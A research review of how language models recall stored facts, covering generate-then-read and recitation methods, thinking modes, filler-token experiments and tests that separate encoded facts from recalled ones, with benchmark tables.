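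With five examples in the prompt, recite-and-answer raised the scores of all four models tested on Natural Questions. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, went from 25.8% to 28.7%, and OpenAI's Codex went from 31.5% to 35.8%. Of the smaller models, UL2 gained 4 points and OPT gained 3. On TriviaQA, UL2 rose from 48.7% to 53.4% and OPT from 45.9% to 49.0%.

But the direct answers came from a single try, while recite-and-answer had 20 tries and a vote. Voting can help even without a passage, so these gains may overstate the effect of recitation. The HotpotQA comparison is fairer because Sun and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, with 20 tries. PaLM scored 20.5% directly, 23.7% with chain of thought and 26.5% with recitation. For UL2 and OPT, recitation beat chain of thought by only about a point. The passages therefore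 seem to improve answers beyond the effect of voting, but how much depends on the model.

### When one model writes and another reads

About a year before these two methods appeared, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried generated text on commonsense questions in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*. They showed GPT-3 five questions, each with a helpful statement they had written by hand, and then sampled 20 statements for each new question. They wrote the example statements so that they would not state the answer directly. For a question about how many wings penguins have, the statement was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird."

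A second model then chose among the possible answers. It computed a probability for each option without any statement and again with each statement in view. The winner was the option that reached the highest probability in any of these runs. For a set of statements k₁ to k₂₀, with k₀ standing for no statement, the model picked the answer a with the largest value of

max p(a | kₘ, q), taken over m = 0, …, 20.

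The statements raised the accuracy of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model with no training on these tasks, from 64.1% to 72.5% on NumerSense, which asks for numbers connected with everyday things. Its accuracy also rose from 39.9% to 47.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 44.9% to 55.0% on QASC, a set of school science questions. Models already trained on the tasks gained less. On QASC, for example, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.3%. The content of the statements mattered, since random sentences from GPT-3 lowered T5's score on CommonsenseQA to 21.8%.

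Because GPT-3 wrote these statements, they could have supplied facts that T5 had never stored, so T5's gains are not evidence about its own hidden knowledge. The gains are better evidence about GPT-3. On a NumerSense development set, GPT-3 got 60.5% when it answered directly after a few examples, while T5 got 67.5% alone and 78.0% with GPT-3's statements. GPT-3 must have put useful information into the statements, but T5 may have been better at drawing the conclusion, so the experiment can't separate GPT-3's failure to recall something from its failure to reason with it.

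Tang and colleagues varied the writer and the reader separately and found that the writer mattered more. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter writer with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the score on Natural Questions from 32.8% to 41.5% when the reader was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. With the large writer, going from the smallest reader to the largest added only 2.4 points. A small reader can therefore do well if a larger model supplies the text.

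Passages written by a weaker model can also lower a stronger model's accuracy. Llama 2 13B scored 71.2% on TriviaQA when it answered directly but only 64.7% after reading passages by Llama 2 7B. The larger model presumably adopted errors from some of the passages that it would not have made on its own.

The same study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat versions that were also trained to follow instructions. Given the opening words of famous quotations, the base Llama 2 70B reproduced the rest better than its chat version did, scoring 60.0 against 44.0 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 100. Base models also tended to write more useful passages. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 29.1% when it answered directly, 32.7% when it used its own passages, and 36.1% when it used passages written by its base model.

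Chat training may have made stored facts harder to bring out, or it may have removed some of them from the weights. A higher score with another model's passages fits both explanations. Either way, a test of a chat model can understate what its base model knows.

### Many passages and a trained reader

GenRead's best-known scores come from a different set-up, in which the reader gets ten generated passages instead of one. Simply sampling ten passages for the same question produces a lot of repetition. Yu and colleagues therefore varied the examples in the generation prompt, using the following procedure:

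1. InstructGPT writes one passage for every question in a training set.
2. GPT-3 turns each passage into a vector of 12,288 numbers, and a standard clustering method sorts the vectors into as many groups as there are passages to generate.
3. For each group, five of its passages with their questions go into a prompt as examples, and InstructGPT writes a passage for the new question. Ten groups give ten passages.

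Examples from different groups are meant to push the model towards different aspects of the question. Using them raised final scores by an average of 2.2 points over plain sampling. Choosing examples at random from the whole training set instead lowered scores by only about a point, so much of the gain came from having examples at all.

The reader was a Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) model, a T5 model that processes each passage separately and combines them when it writes the answer. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the training questions of each set. The table shows exact-match scores on the test questions.

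| Passages | Size of reader | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from Wikipedia, found by DPR | 770 million | 67.6 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| 10 from Wikipedia, found by DPR | 3 billion | 66.3 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| 10 from Google | 3 billion | 70.1 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| 10 generated | 3 billion | 71.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Generated and DPR passages together | 3 billion | 74.3 | 56.2 | 54.0 |

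The generated passages beat the 100 retrieved ones by about 4 points on TriviaQA and WebQuestions but lost by almost 6 on Natural Questions. They beat Google's results by at most 1.5 points. Only the largest version of InstructGPT wrote passages good enough to beat DPR; the smaller versions had up to 6.7 billion parameters.

These results reflect more than prompting. Fine-tuning changed the reader's weights, the examples in the generation prompts came from training questions, and the reader was a different model from the writer. Training on questions from the same source can raise a score a great deal even without documents. The fine-tuned T5 model that Yu and colleagues list for comparison reached 40.8% on WebQuestions, while the much larger InstructGPT got 18.6% without such training. A large part of the difference between GenRead's 24.6% with fixed weights and its 54.4% here may therefore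 come from learning what kind of answer is correct for this question set.

Sun and colleagues also used fine-tuning in a second version of their method. They identified each Wikipedia passage by its position, such as the second paragraph under "Enforcement" in the article "Child support". They had PaLM sample several such headings, removed duplicates, and had it write the matching passages by greedy decoding, so that the topics varied but the text stayed close to the most probable wording. PaLM couldn't do this reliably from a prompt, so they fine-tuned it on Wikipedia passages paired with headings and machine-written questions.

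With five examples, this version scored 32.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 28.7% for ordinary recitation. The extra 3.5 points are hard to interpret because the fine-tuning passages came from pages that Google had returned for real queries, the same kind of source as the test questions. The training may therefore have taught PaLM some new facts as well as how to recall those it already knew.

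Tang and colleagues deliberately used training to add knowledge. They continued training Llama 2 on the full text of novels and film scripts, then had it write passages about them. Chat models without this extra training used the passages to answer questions about the stories. When the system had to find the right story among all of them, the 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 30.8% with passages from the better of two trained Llama 2 models, compared with 32.9% using the retriever Contriever and 26.9% using the retriever BM25. When the question named the story, passages from a trained model raised the score to 38.3%, ahead of both retrievers at about 36%. Generate-then-read can therefore also use facts that training has just added, but the gain then depends on the new weights.

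### Repetition, missing facts and errors

As a model generates more passages, each one adds less new information. On Natural Questions, a single passage generated with clustered examples contained the right answer 48.0% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the top passage found by DPR. With ten passages, at least one contained the answer for 70.9% of questions, compared with 74.5% for DPR. With 20, the figures were 74.5% and 79.5%. On TriviaQA, the generated passages stayed ahead of DPR's, but going from 10 to 20 added only 2 points.

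Many questions have more than one accepted answer, and repetition makes it harder to cover them all. On Natural Questions, ten generated passages contained an average of 1.04 different accepted answers per question, compared with 1.19 for ten passages retrieved by DPR. On the other two datasets, the generated passages contained slightly more accepted answers than DPR's. When Yu and colleagues sampled ten passages for a question about what type of music Mozart composed, nine mentioned chamber music, and clustering made the accepted answers only slightly more varied.

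Another problem with Natural Questions is that about 16.5% of its questions have answers that change over time, while its answer key is based on Wikipedia from 2018. Asked who had the most followers on Instagram, GenRead answered Cristiano Ronaldo, which was correct by then, but the key listed Selena Gomez. With updated answers, GenRead's score rose from 45.6% to 49.1%. In ordinary use, though, it is usually the model's knowledge that is out of date, because it stops when training ends. Sun and colleagues note that updating it means training the model again.

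Exact match also wrongly rejected more answers from GenRead than from the system that used DPR, 14 compared with 7 in a sample of 100 questions. The answer key uses Wikipedia's exact wording, so a reader model that copies from Wikipedia is more likely to match it. For one question, the key listed the actor "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer", and GenRead lost the point because it left out the middle name.

Some passages were false. For 12 questions in the same sample, none of the generated passages contained the right answer, and for 8 of these the model had made something up. In one passage it wrongly wrote that Will Byers dies in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, and in another it named the wrong actor as the judge in *Good Will Hunting*. True and false passages both read like an encyclopedia, so neither the reader nor a user can tell from the style which ones to trust.

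Sun and colleagues traced where recitation failed on 1,024 TriviaQA questions. For UL2, the outcomes were:

| Outcome over 20 tries | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The right answer won the vote | 53.4% |
| The right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote | 19.8% |
| A passage contained the right answer, but the model never gave it | 5.7% |
| No passage contained the right answer, and the model never gave it | 21.1% |

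UL2 therefore gave the right answer at least once on 73.2% of the questions, about 20 points more than its final score. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, as with any pass@k score, but choosing the right answer seems to have been nearly as large a problem as producing it.

In the individual tries, more than a quarter of UL2's correct answers followed a passage that did not contain the answer. In those cases, UL2 may have been able to answer without any passage, or the passage may have helped in some way other than providing words to copy.

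To see how much room for improvement was left, Sun and colleagues also gave the models passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. On Natural Questions, this raised Codex's score from 31.5% to 49.3%, so recitation, at 35.8%, achieved about a quarter of that gain. UL2 rose from 10.2% to 41.0%, and recitation achieved only about an eighth of that gain. These fractions don't measure how much stored knowledge recitation brought out, because the annotated passages also supplied facts that the models had never learned. Even when given the passage, Codex failed about half of the questions under exact match, so reading errors and strict scoring can greatly lower a model's score even when it has the information it needs.

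### Generated and retrieved text together

The two kinds of text fail on different questions, so combining them helps. In the tests with a fine-tuned reader, using both beat retrieved passages alone by almost 6 points on average and generated passages alone by more than 4. When Yu and colleagues replaced ten of DPR's passages with ten generated ones, the mixture still did better than DPR alone, so the gain didn't come only from having more to read.

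Sun and colleagues found that whether retrieval or recitation worked better depended on the model. With the top BM25 passage, UL2 scored 16.3% on Natural Questions, 2 points more than with recitation. Codex scored 33.2% with BM25, almost 3 points less than with recitation. The stronger model could recite more, so a mediocre search result was less useful to it. Liu and colleagues found that the comparison also depended on the quality of the retrieved text. On NumerSense, GPT-3's statements helped more than sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts. On a set of true-or-false claims, they helped about as much as Google snippets. On QASC, the retrieved text consisted of the facts from which the question writers had built the questions, and the score was 76.9% with that text, compared with 58.3% with GPT-3's statements.

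In *From Retrieval to Generation*, Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) compared generated and retrieved passages again, using newer open models as readers. Llama 3.1 8B, with fixed weights, scored 21.5% on Natural Questions with generated passages, 23.2% with passages from DPR and up to 25.0% with both. It reached 29.6% when another language model first ranked the passages by relevance. On TriviaQA, generated passages were ahead of DPR's by 5 points. These results don't show how much a model gains from its own writing, because the generated passages appear to have come from a separate model and the readers weren't tested without passages.

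Some of their other results look unreliable. Gemma 2 9B scored 19.78% on Natural Questions with each of four retrievers, although the best retriever had the answer in its top passage more than twice as often as the worst. The most likely reason is an error in the experiment or the table, so the model's low retrieval scores are poor evidence against retrieval. Combining sources still helped when the reader was fine-tuned. A version of Llama 2 7B trained on both kinds of passages scored 57.4% on Natural Questions and 75.7% on TriviaQA. It did somewhat better than the combined system of Yu and colleagues on those two benchmarks, but worse on WebQuestions.

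The choice also depends on how much computation each method needs. DPR has to convert all 21 million Wikipedia passages into vectors once, but each search after that takes little computation. InstructGPT needs no preparation, but writing ten passages takes about 3,000 times as much computation as one DPR search. Yu and colleagues estimated that generation took less computation overall for up to roughly 2,500 questions. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to read the passages and depends on the size of the models at the time.

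Later methods changed what the model writes. The survey *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025) lists several. In HintQA, the model writes hints instead of a passage. In Self-Prompting, it makes up practice questions, with passages and explanations, and uses them as examples in its prompt. In MedGENIE, a medical model writes background from several angles for medical questions.

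*PAIRS* (2025) describes a system that retrieves text only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient, and answers other questions directly. The questions it answered directly were mostly easy, and adding retrieved text to them sometimes lowered the score. In one example, the model had to compare people's birth dates. It wrote the correct dates in its own background text and gave the right answer. Search results can mislead the model when they lack the information needed for such a comparison.

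## Controlled experiments: why writing first helps recall

Models often answer more benchmark questions correctly after writing a passage, but the benchmark results don't show why. The passage's content might help, or processing more tokens might help regardless of their content. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues separated these effects by studying thinking, the text that many recent models write before their final answer. This text resembles the passage in generate-then-read, except that the model learned to write it in training and needs no special prompt.

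### The same model with thinking on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so a difference in scores between them can't come from a difference in stored knowledge. Without search, each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, answering each question 100 times. The questions from EntityQuestions were about who makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book or whom a person married.

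Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. On SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of k. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap would shrink as k grows, because with enough tries the model would also find those answers without thinking. Gekhman and colleagues therefore conclude that thinking brings out answers that are otherwise practically out of reach.

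The Qwen result is less clear than the others because the sampling settings differed between modes. The model chose each token from the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability with thinking on, but only 80% with thinking off. A correct answer that began with a token outside that 80% could therefore never appear with thinking off, however many tries the model had. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same settings in both modes.

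To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues combined the gains at all values of k into one number:

Ω = Σ k × (onₖ − offₖ) / offₖ ÷ Σ k, summed over k = 1, …, 100

Here onₖ and offₖ are the pass@k scores with thinking on and off. Values of k above 50 get about three quarters of the weight. Ω was higher for weaker models, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that these models have more knowledge they can't easily recall. But Ω measures relative gains, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts five times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. This could explain at least part of the pattern, since weaker models start lower.

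Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, also found that thinking helps recall. They forced three models to leave their thinking empty, which lowered scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than a point on either set. They also added "think step-by-step" to the prompt when thinking was already on, which raised scores by another 0.8 points on average across four models. On mathematics problems, the same phrase slightly lowered the scores of three of the four. Ma and Hewitt suggest that training on mathematics and code taught the models to think well about those subjects but less well about recalling facts.

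The benefit varies a lot between models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking and found that thinking raised factual accuracy in 18 of them. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. Many of the losses came from models that refused to answer more often when thinking. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest ones, as one would expect if the models had never stored those facts.

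### Multi-step questions and guessing

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether thinking helps by breaking a question into steps, as it does in mathematics. They compared the simple questions in SimpleQA Verified with those labelled as requiring reasoning or several steps, and found no evidence of a larger relative gain on the complex ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they couldn't rule out that the gain on complex questions was zero. These estimates are imprecise because 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one step.

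Thinking does seem to help models with multi-step questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested six models on SimpleQA and on FRAMES, whose questions often combine several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). Five of the six models gained more from thinking on FRAMES than on SimpleQA. GPT-5's score rose from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES and from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA. Breaking a question into steps can add to the benefit of thinking, but it can't explain the gains on questions that need only one fact.

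Guessing is harder to rule out. A model that attempts more questions will usually get more right, even if it recalls nothing new. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when they were sure, and counted wrong answers separately from unanswered questions. The table gives their SimpleQA results in percent, without and with thinking. The last column is calculated from the other two.

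| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8 → 9 |

With thinking, GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so extra guessing can't explain the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave many more correct answers, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted hardly changed. Without thinking, it had left 58% of the questions unanswered. About a third of its additional attempts were correct, so they weren't blind guesses. But it might have given the same answers without thinking if the prompt had required an answer.

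This matters because Gekhman and colleagues tested the mechanisms on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 20.6% on SimpleQA Verified without thinking. That is well above the 12.6% that Zhao and colleagues measured on a sample of the original SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore probably left fewer questions unanswered in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, so extra attempts would account for less of the gain.

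Thinking can also raise pass@k by making the answers more varied, because each new train of thought may lead to a different guess. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain on EntityQuestions, because the questions have so many possible answers. Thinking also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-try accuracy there from 45.7% to about 57%, which variety alone would not do.

### Extra computation

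A network processes every token through all its layers, and later tokens can draw on the results through attention. So even meaningless text between the question and the answer could let the network do more intermediate computation. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length before the model answered. Single-try accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

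Gekhman and colleagues also ran the model in thinking mode with "Let me think." written only once, in case the model works better in that mode, perhaps because it saw more examples of it in training. The longer text, which repeats the phrase, gave consistently better pass@k. Neither version contains information about the question, so the difference must come from length.

In one example, the model had to give the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking off, it answered 2019. With thinking on, it restated the question, planned a web search that it couldn't carry out, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered correctly with the long meaningless text, but not with the single sentence. Luck could explain this example, since the model was only a year off without thinking, so the averages over many questions are better evidence.

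In a separate experiment on selecting traces (the thinking text from each try), the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with its normal thinking. Compared with those scores, the repeated meaningless sentence produced about three quarters of the single-try gain on SimpleQA Verified and more than four fifths on EntityQuestions. These shares are approximate because the experiment left out 25 SimpleQA Verified questions and 39 EntityQuestions questions. They also include any benefit of thinking mode itself. At higher values of k, the meaningless sentence remained clearly behind normal thinking.

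More text did not always help. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with small fluctuations until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit with real thinking, as longer thinking did not consistently raise accuracy across 14 models. When o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much, its score barely changed, and GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 points with longer thinking.

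Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions that required adding a number to a recalled fact. Filler such as dots raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%, though the gain faded when the filler was very long. DeepSeek V3 had no reinforcement learning for step-by-step thinking, so the effect does not seem to require such training. But *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect from filler when results from many benchmarks were pooled, although repeating the question helped some models a little. Extra computation may therefore help only with certain models and tasks.

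Computation also can't supply a fact that the weights lack. Zhao and colleagues express this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let c be the question, A the correct answer, M the trained model and R its final response. Any method that only runs the model, however often and for however long, satisfies

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

So the response can't carry more information about the answer than the model does. If there are m equally likely answers and I(A; M | c) is measured in bits, the chance of an error is at least

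1 − (I(A; M | c) + 1) / log₂ m

If there are 1,000 possible answers and the model has no information about which is right, the bound gives an error rate of at least 90%. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Thinking can still help when the information is in the weights but a direct answer fails to use it. This may be true of many facts in leading models, since Calderon and colleagues found that these models had encoded nearly all the facts tested but struggled to recall many of them.

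### Related facts

What the model writes while thinking also affects recall. Gekhman and colleagues found that traces for simple questions often contained lists of possible answers, search plans or facts related to the question, and few chains of reasoning. They compare the effect of these facts to priming in human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

To isolate the facts, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro list every complete factual statement in each trace. Gemini 2.5 Flash then removed statements that only repeated the question. Finally, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed any statement that presented either the correct answer or the tested model's answer as the answer to the question. A statement could stay if it mentioned one of these answers in another context, such as naming a book's author in a statement about a different book.

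They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the list with thinking turned off. This is generate-then-read on a small scale, but the filtering makes it much harder for the model to copy the answer than in GenRead. As a control, the model read the sentence "There is no factual information in the context." repeated to the same length.

The short list recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking and did much better than the control. Because thinking was off in both conditions, a preference for thinking mode can't explain the difference. Putting the list where the thinking normally goes worked even better. On EntityQuestions, that version matched full thinking with far fewer tokens.

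Gekhman and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removed every statement mentioning the answer. The gain shrank but was still considerably larger than with the control text. Some of the original gain therefore came from seeing the answer's name, but related facts helped even without it. A list of facts also adds tokens, so its effect overlaps with that of the repeated sentence, and each can recover most of a gain.

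In one example, the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The filter then removed the statement about the tenth king, and the model still answered Birendra when given the remaining list with thinking off. When given meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. The facts helped, but this isn't a clear case of priming, because listing kings in order is also a way of counting to the tenth. EntityQuestions is better evidence, since finding a book's author or a person's spouse doesn't require counting.

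These experiments show that the facts can help, but a user couldn't copy the filtering procedure directly, because it relied on a stronger model to prepare the lists and on the correct answer to decide what to remove. In ordinary generate-then-read, the model has to use whatever it writes, including false statements.

### False facts and lost answers

Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact in about 200,000 traces separately, using web search. They discarded traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't settle, and called the rest clean if all their facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They also checked by hand ten facts labeled correct and ten labeled incorrect, and agreed with all 20 labels. But they had told the model to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence, so some true but obscure facts may have counted as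 false.

On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct final answer, compared with 26.4% of traces containing a hallucinated fact, so the model failed about a quarter more often after a hallucination. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%, so it failed more than twice as often.

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They excluded questions that the model always or never answered correctly. They then fitted a line to predict a question's success rate after hallucinated traces from its success rate after clean ones. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They interpret a slope below 1 as a harmful effect of false facts.

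Random noise in the clean success rates can also lower the slope. Suppose false facts had no effect, the true success rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, and each measured rate came from only ten traces. The slope would still be about 0.85. Many questions probably had more traces and therefore less noise, so false facts may still do some harm, but the slopes alone are weak evidence of it. The test also can't show whether a false fact causes a wrong answer or is just a sign that recall was already failing on that try.

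Choosing traces by their facts raised expected accuracy, as a simulation with the 100 traces per question showed:

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Selecting traces that state facts needs no outside information, but selecting those whose facts are all correct relied on web search. That part of the gain therefore doesn't come from prompting alone, and someone with a search tool could look up the answer directly.

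Thinking can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared models' answers to the same TriviaQA questions with and without thinking. For Qwen3-8B, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.74% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 7.50%, a net gain of only 4.24 percentage points. Across Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, thinking corrected between 10% and 12% of the answers and made between 5% and 8% wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 4.1% to 4.6%.

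In one case, Qwen3 correctly answered without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Some of the changes between modes may be random, because the model sampled its answers, so two runs in the same mode would also differ on some questions. Still, the counts show that thinking can change which facts a model states much more than it raises average accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly with thinking on, but 63.9% in at least one of the two modes.

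### Training a model to prime itself

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to write helpful facts. For each question, the model first sees up to ten short retrieved statements, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. Ying and colleagues removed every statement that contained the correct answer, leaving related information as a cue.

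In the first stage, called explicit priming, the model adds its own statements to the retrieved ones. A second model reads all the statements and answers the question, and training rewards the first model when that answer is right. Because the second model's weights never change, any improvement must come from the added statements. In the second stage, called implicit reasoning, the first model learns to think and then answer the question itself, given only the retrieved statements.

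Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24.4% on three sets of multi-step questions when it answered directly. The first stage raised this to 31.3%, and both stages raised it to 33.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the priming stage reached 28.0%. Self-Ask, a prompt that makes the model ask and answer its own smaller questions, reached 28.9% without any training.

Prompting did nearly as well as training on four question sets that Ying and colleagues had not used for training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.6% when answering directly, 38.9% after both training stages and 38.2% with recite-and-answer, which changes no weights. Qwen3-8B scored 41.4% after training and 39.3% without it but with thinking on. Training therefore had its clearest advantage over prompting on the kinds of questions it had used.

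In a closed-book test, the model wrote statements from the question alone, without the retrieved ones, and then answered. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the multi-step sets, the untrained model scored 24.2%. The first training stage raised this to 30.0%, and the second added only 0.1 points. When the model could see the retrieved statements, the second stage added about 3 points, so that stage seems to have helped more with using the input than with recalling facts. Some of the closed-book gain may also come from new learning, because the model had trained on other questions from the same set.

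When the untrained model could see the retrieved statements, writing its own before answering barely raised its score, from 27.2% when it answered directly to 27.6%. In this set-up, prompting the model to add facts was not enough, and it had to learn which facts were useful.

Ying and colleagues also tried to establish where the added statements came from. GPT-4o judged that between 80% and 96% of them did not follow from the retrieved text, and the researchers attribute these to the model's parameters. But invented statements would not follow from the retrieved text either. The share was 95% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, yet it was the only model that did not reliably benefit from the method.

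Ying and colleagues also ran a test using only added statements that were true and did not follow from the retrieved text. They hid one part of each statement and had models fill it in. Untrained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters did well on subjects and relations but filled in fewer than 27% of the objects correctly. The trained 7-billion-parameter model got 35.2% of the objects right, more than the untrained 72-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that training improved access to stored facts, but the trained model had an advantage because it had written the test statements itself.

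## Facts that are stored but not stated

When a model answers a question correctly only after thinking, the fact was probably already stored in its weights. To count such facts, researchers need a test that can detect a stored fact even when the model answers the ordinary question wrong. One approach tests how the model responds to the text that leads up to a fact, and another uses the model's internal state while it processes a possible answer. The two have led to different views of how much knowledge a better prompt could bring out.

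### One fact, ten questions

For the behavioural test, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the text. For example, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The band is the subject and Paterson is the object.

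Each fact has ten questions. Two test storage. In one, the model gets the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name should appear, and continues it. In the other, the unfinished sentence is replaced by a question about the bassist's name, because chat models may continue a text in some other sensible way. Four ordinary questions come without the text. Two ask who the bassist was, in different wordings, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the ordinary questions.

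Each model answers every question eight times, and a grading model marks the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out refusals and answers that are only partly right. A model has encoded a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions. The storage questions always run with thinking off, so that the model has less chance to work the answer out. The ordinary questions run both ways, which gives five profiles:

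| Profile | Passes a storage question | Knows the fact without thinking | Knows the fact with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a model names Paterson in six of eight continuations of the Wikipedia text. It has encoded the fact, since 6/8 is above 0.5. Asked for the bassist without the text, it is right five times out of eight with one wording and six with the other. On the reverse questions, which ask for the band, it is right only three times with one wording and twice with the other. Because the reverse questions fall below 0.5, the model doesn't know the fact under this definition, even though it can usually name the bassist. If thinking raises both reverse questions above four right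 answers out of eight and the bassist questions also stay above four, the profile is recall with thinking. Otherwise, it is a recall failure.

### How much the models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows results for eight of them. The figures are percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall only with thinking | Recall failure | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
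|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but 26% to 34% of all facts were encoded and could not be recalled directly (the paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%). Thinking reduced this share to 11% to 12%, so most of the remaining errors were failures of recall. GPT-5.2 had encoded fewer of the facts, but recall failures still made up more than 70% of its remaining errors.

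The high storage figures apply to facts that models are especially likely to have stored. Developers are likely to include the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages in training data, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately looked for facts that even small models might have stored. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5 has stored 95% of everything a user might ask about.

Larger Gemma models stored more facts and were better at recalling them. Of the facts each model had encoded, the share it could recall directly rose from 6% for the smallest model to 47% for the largest. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these models that a larger size increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve recall. The share of all facts with a recall failure did rise, from 13% to about 32%, but the smallest model's share was low because it had stored so few facts that it could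 fail to recall.

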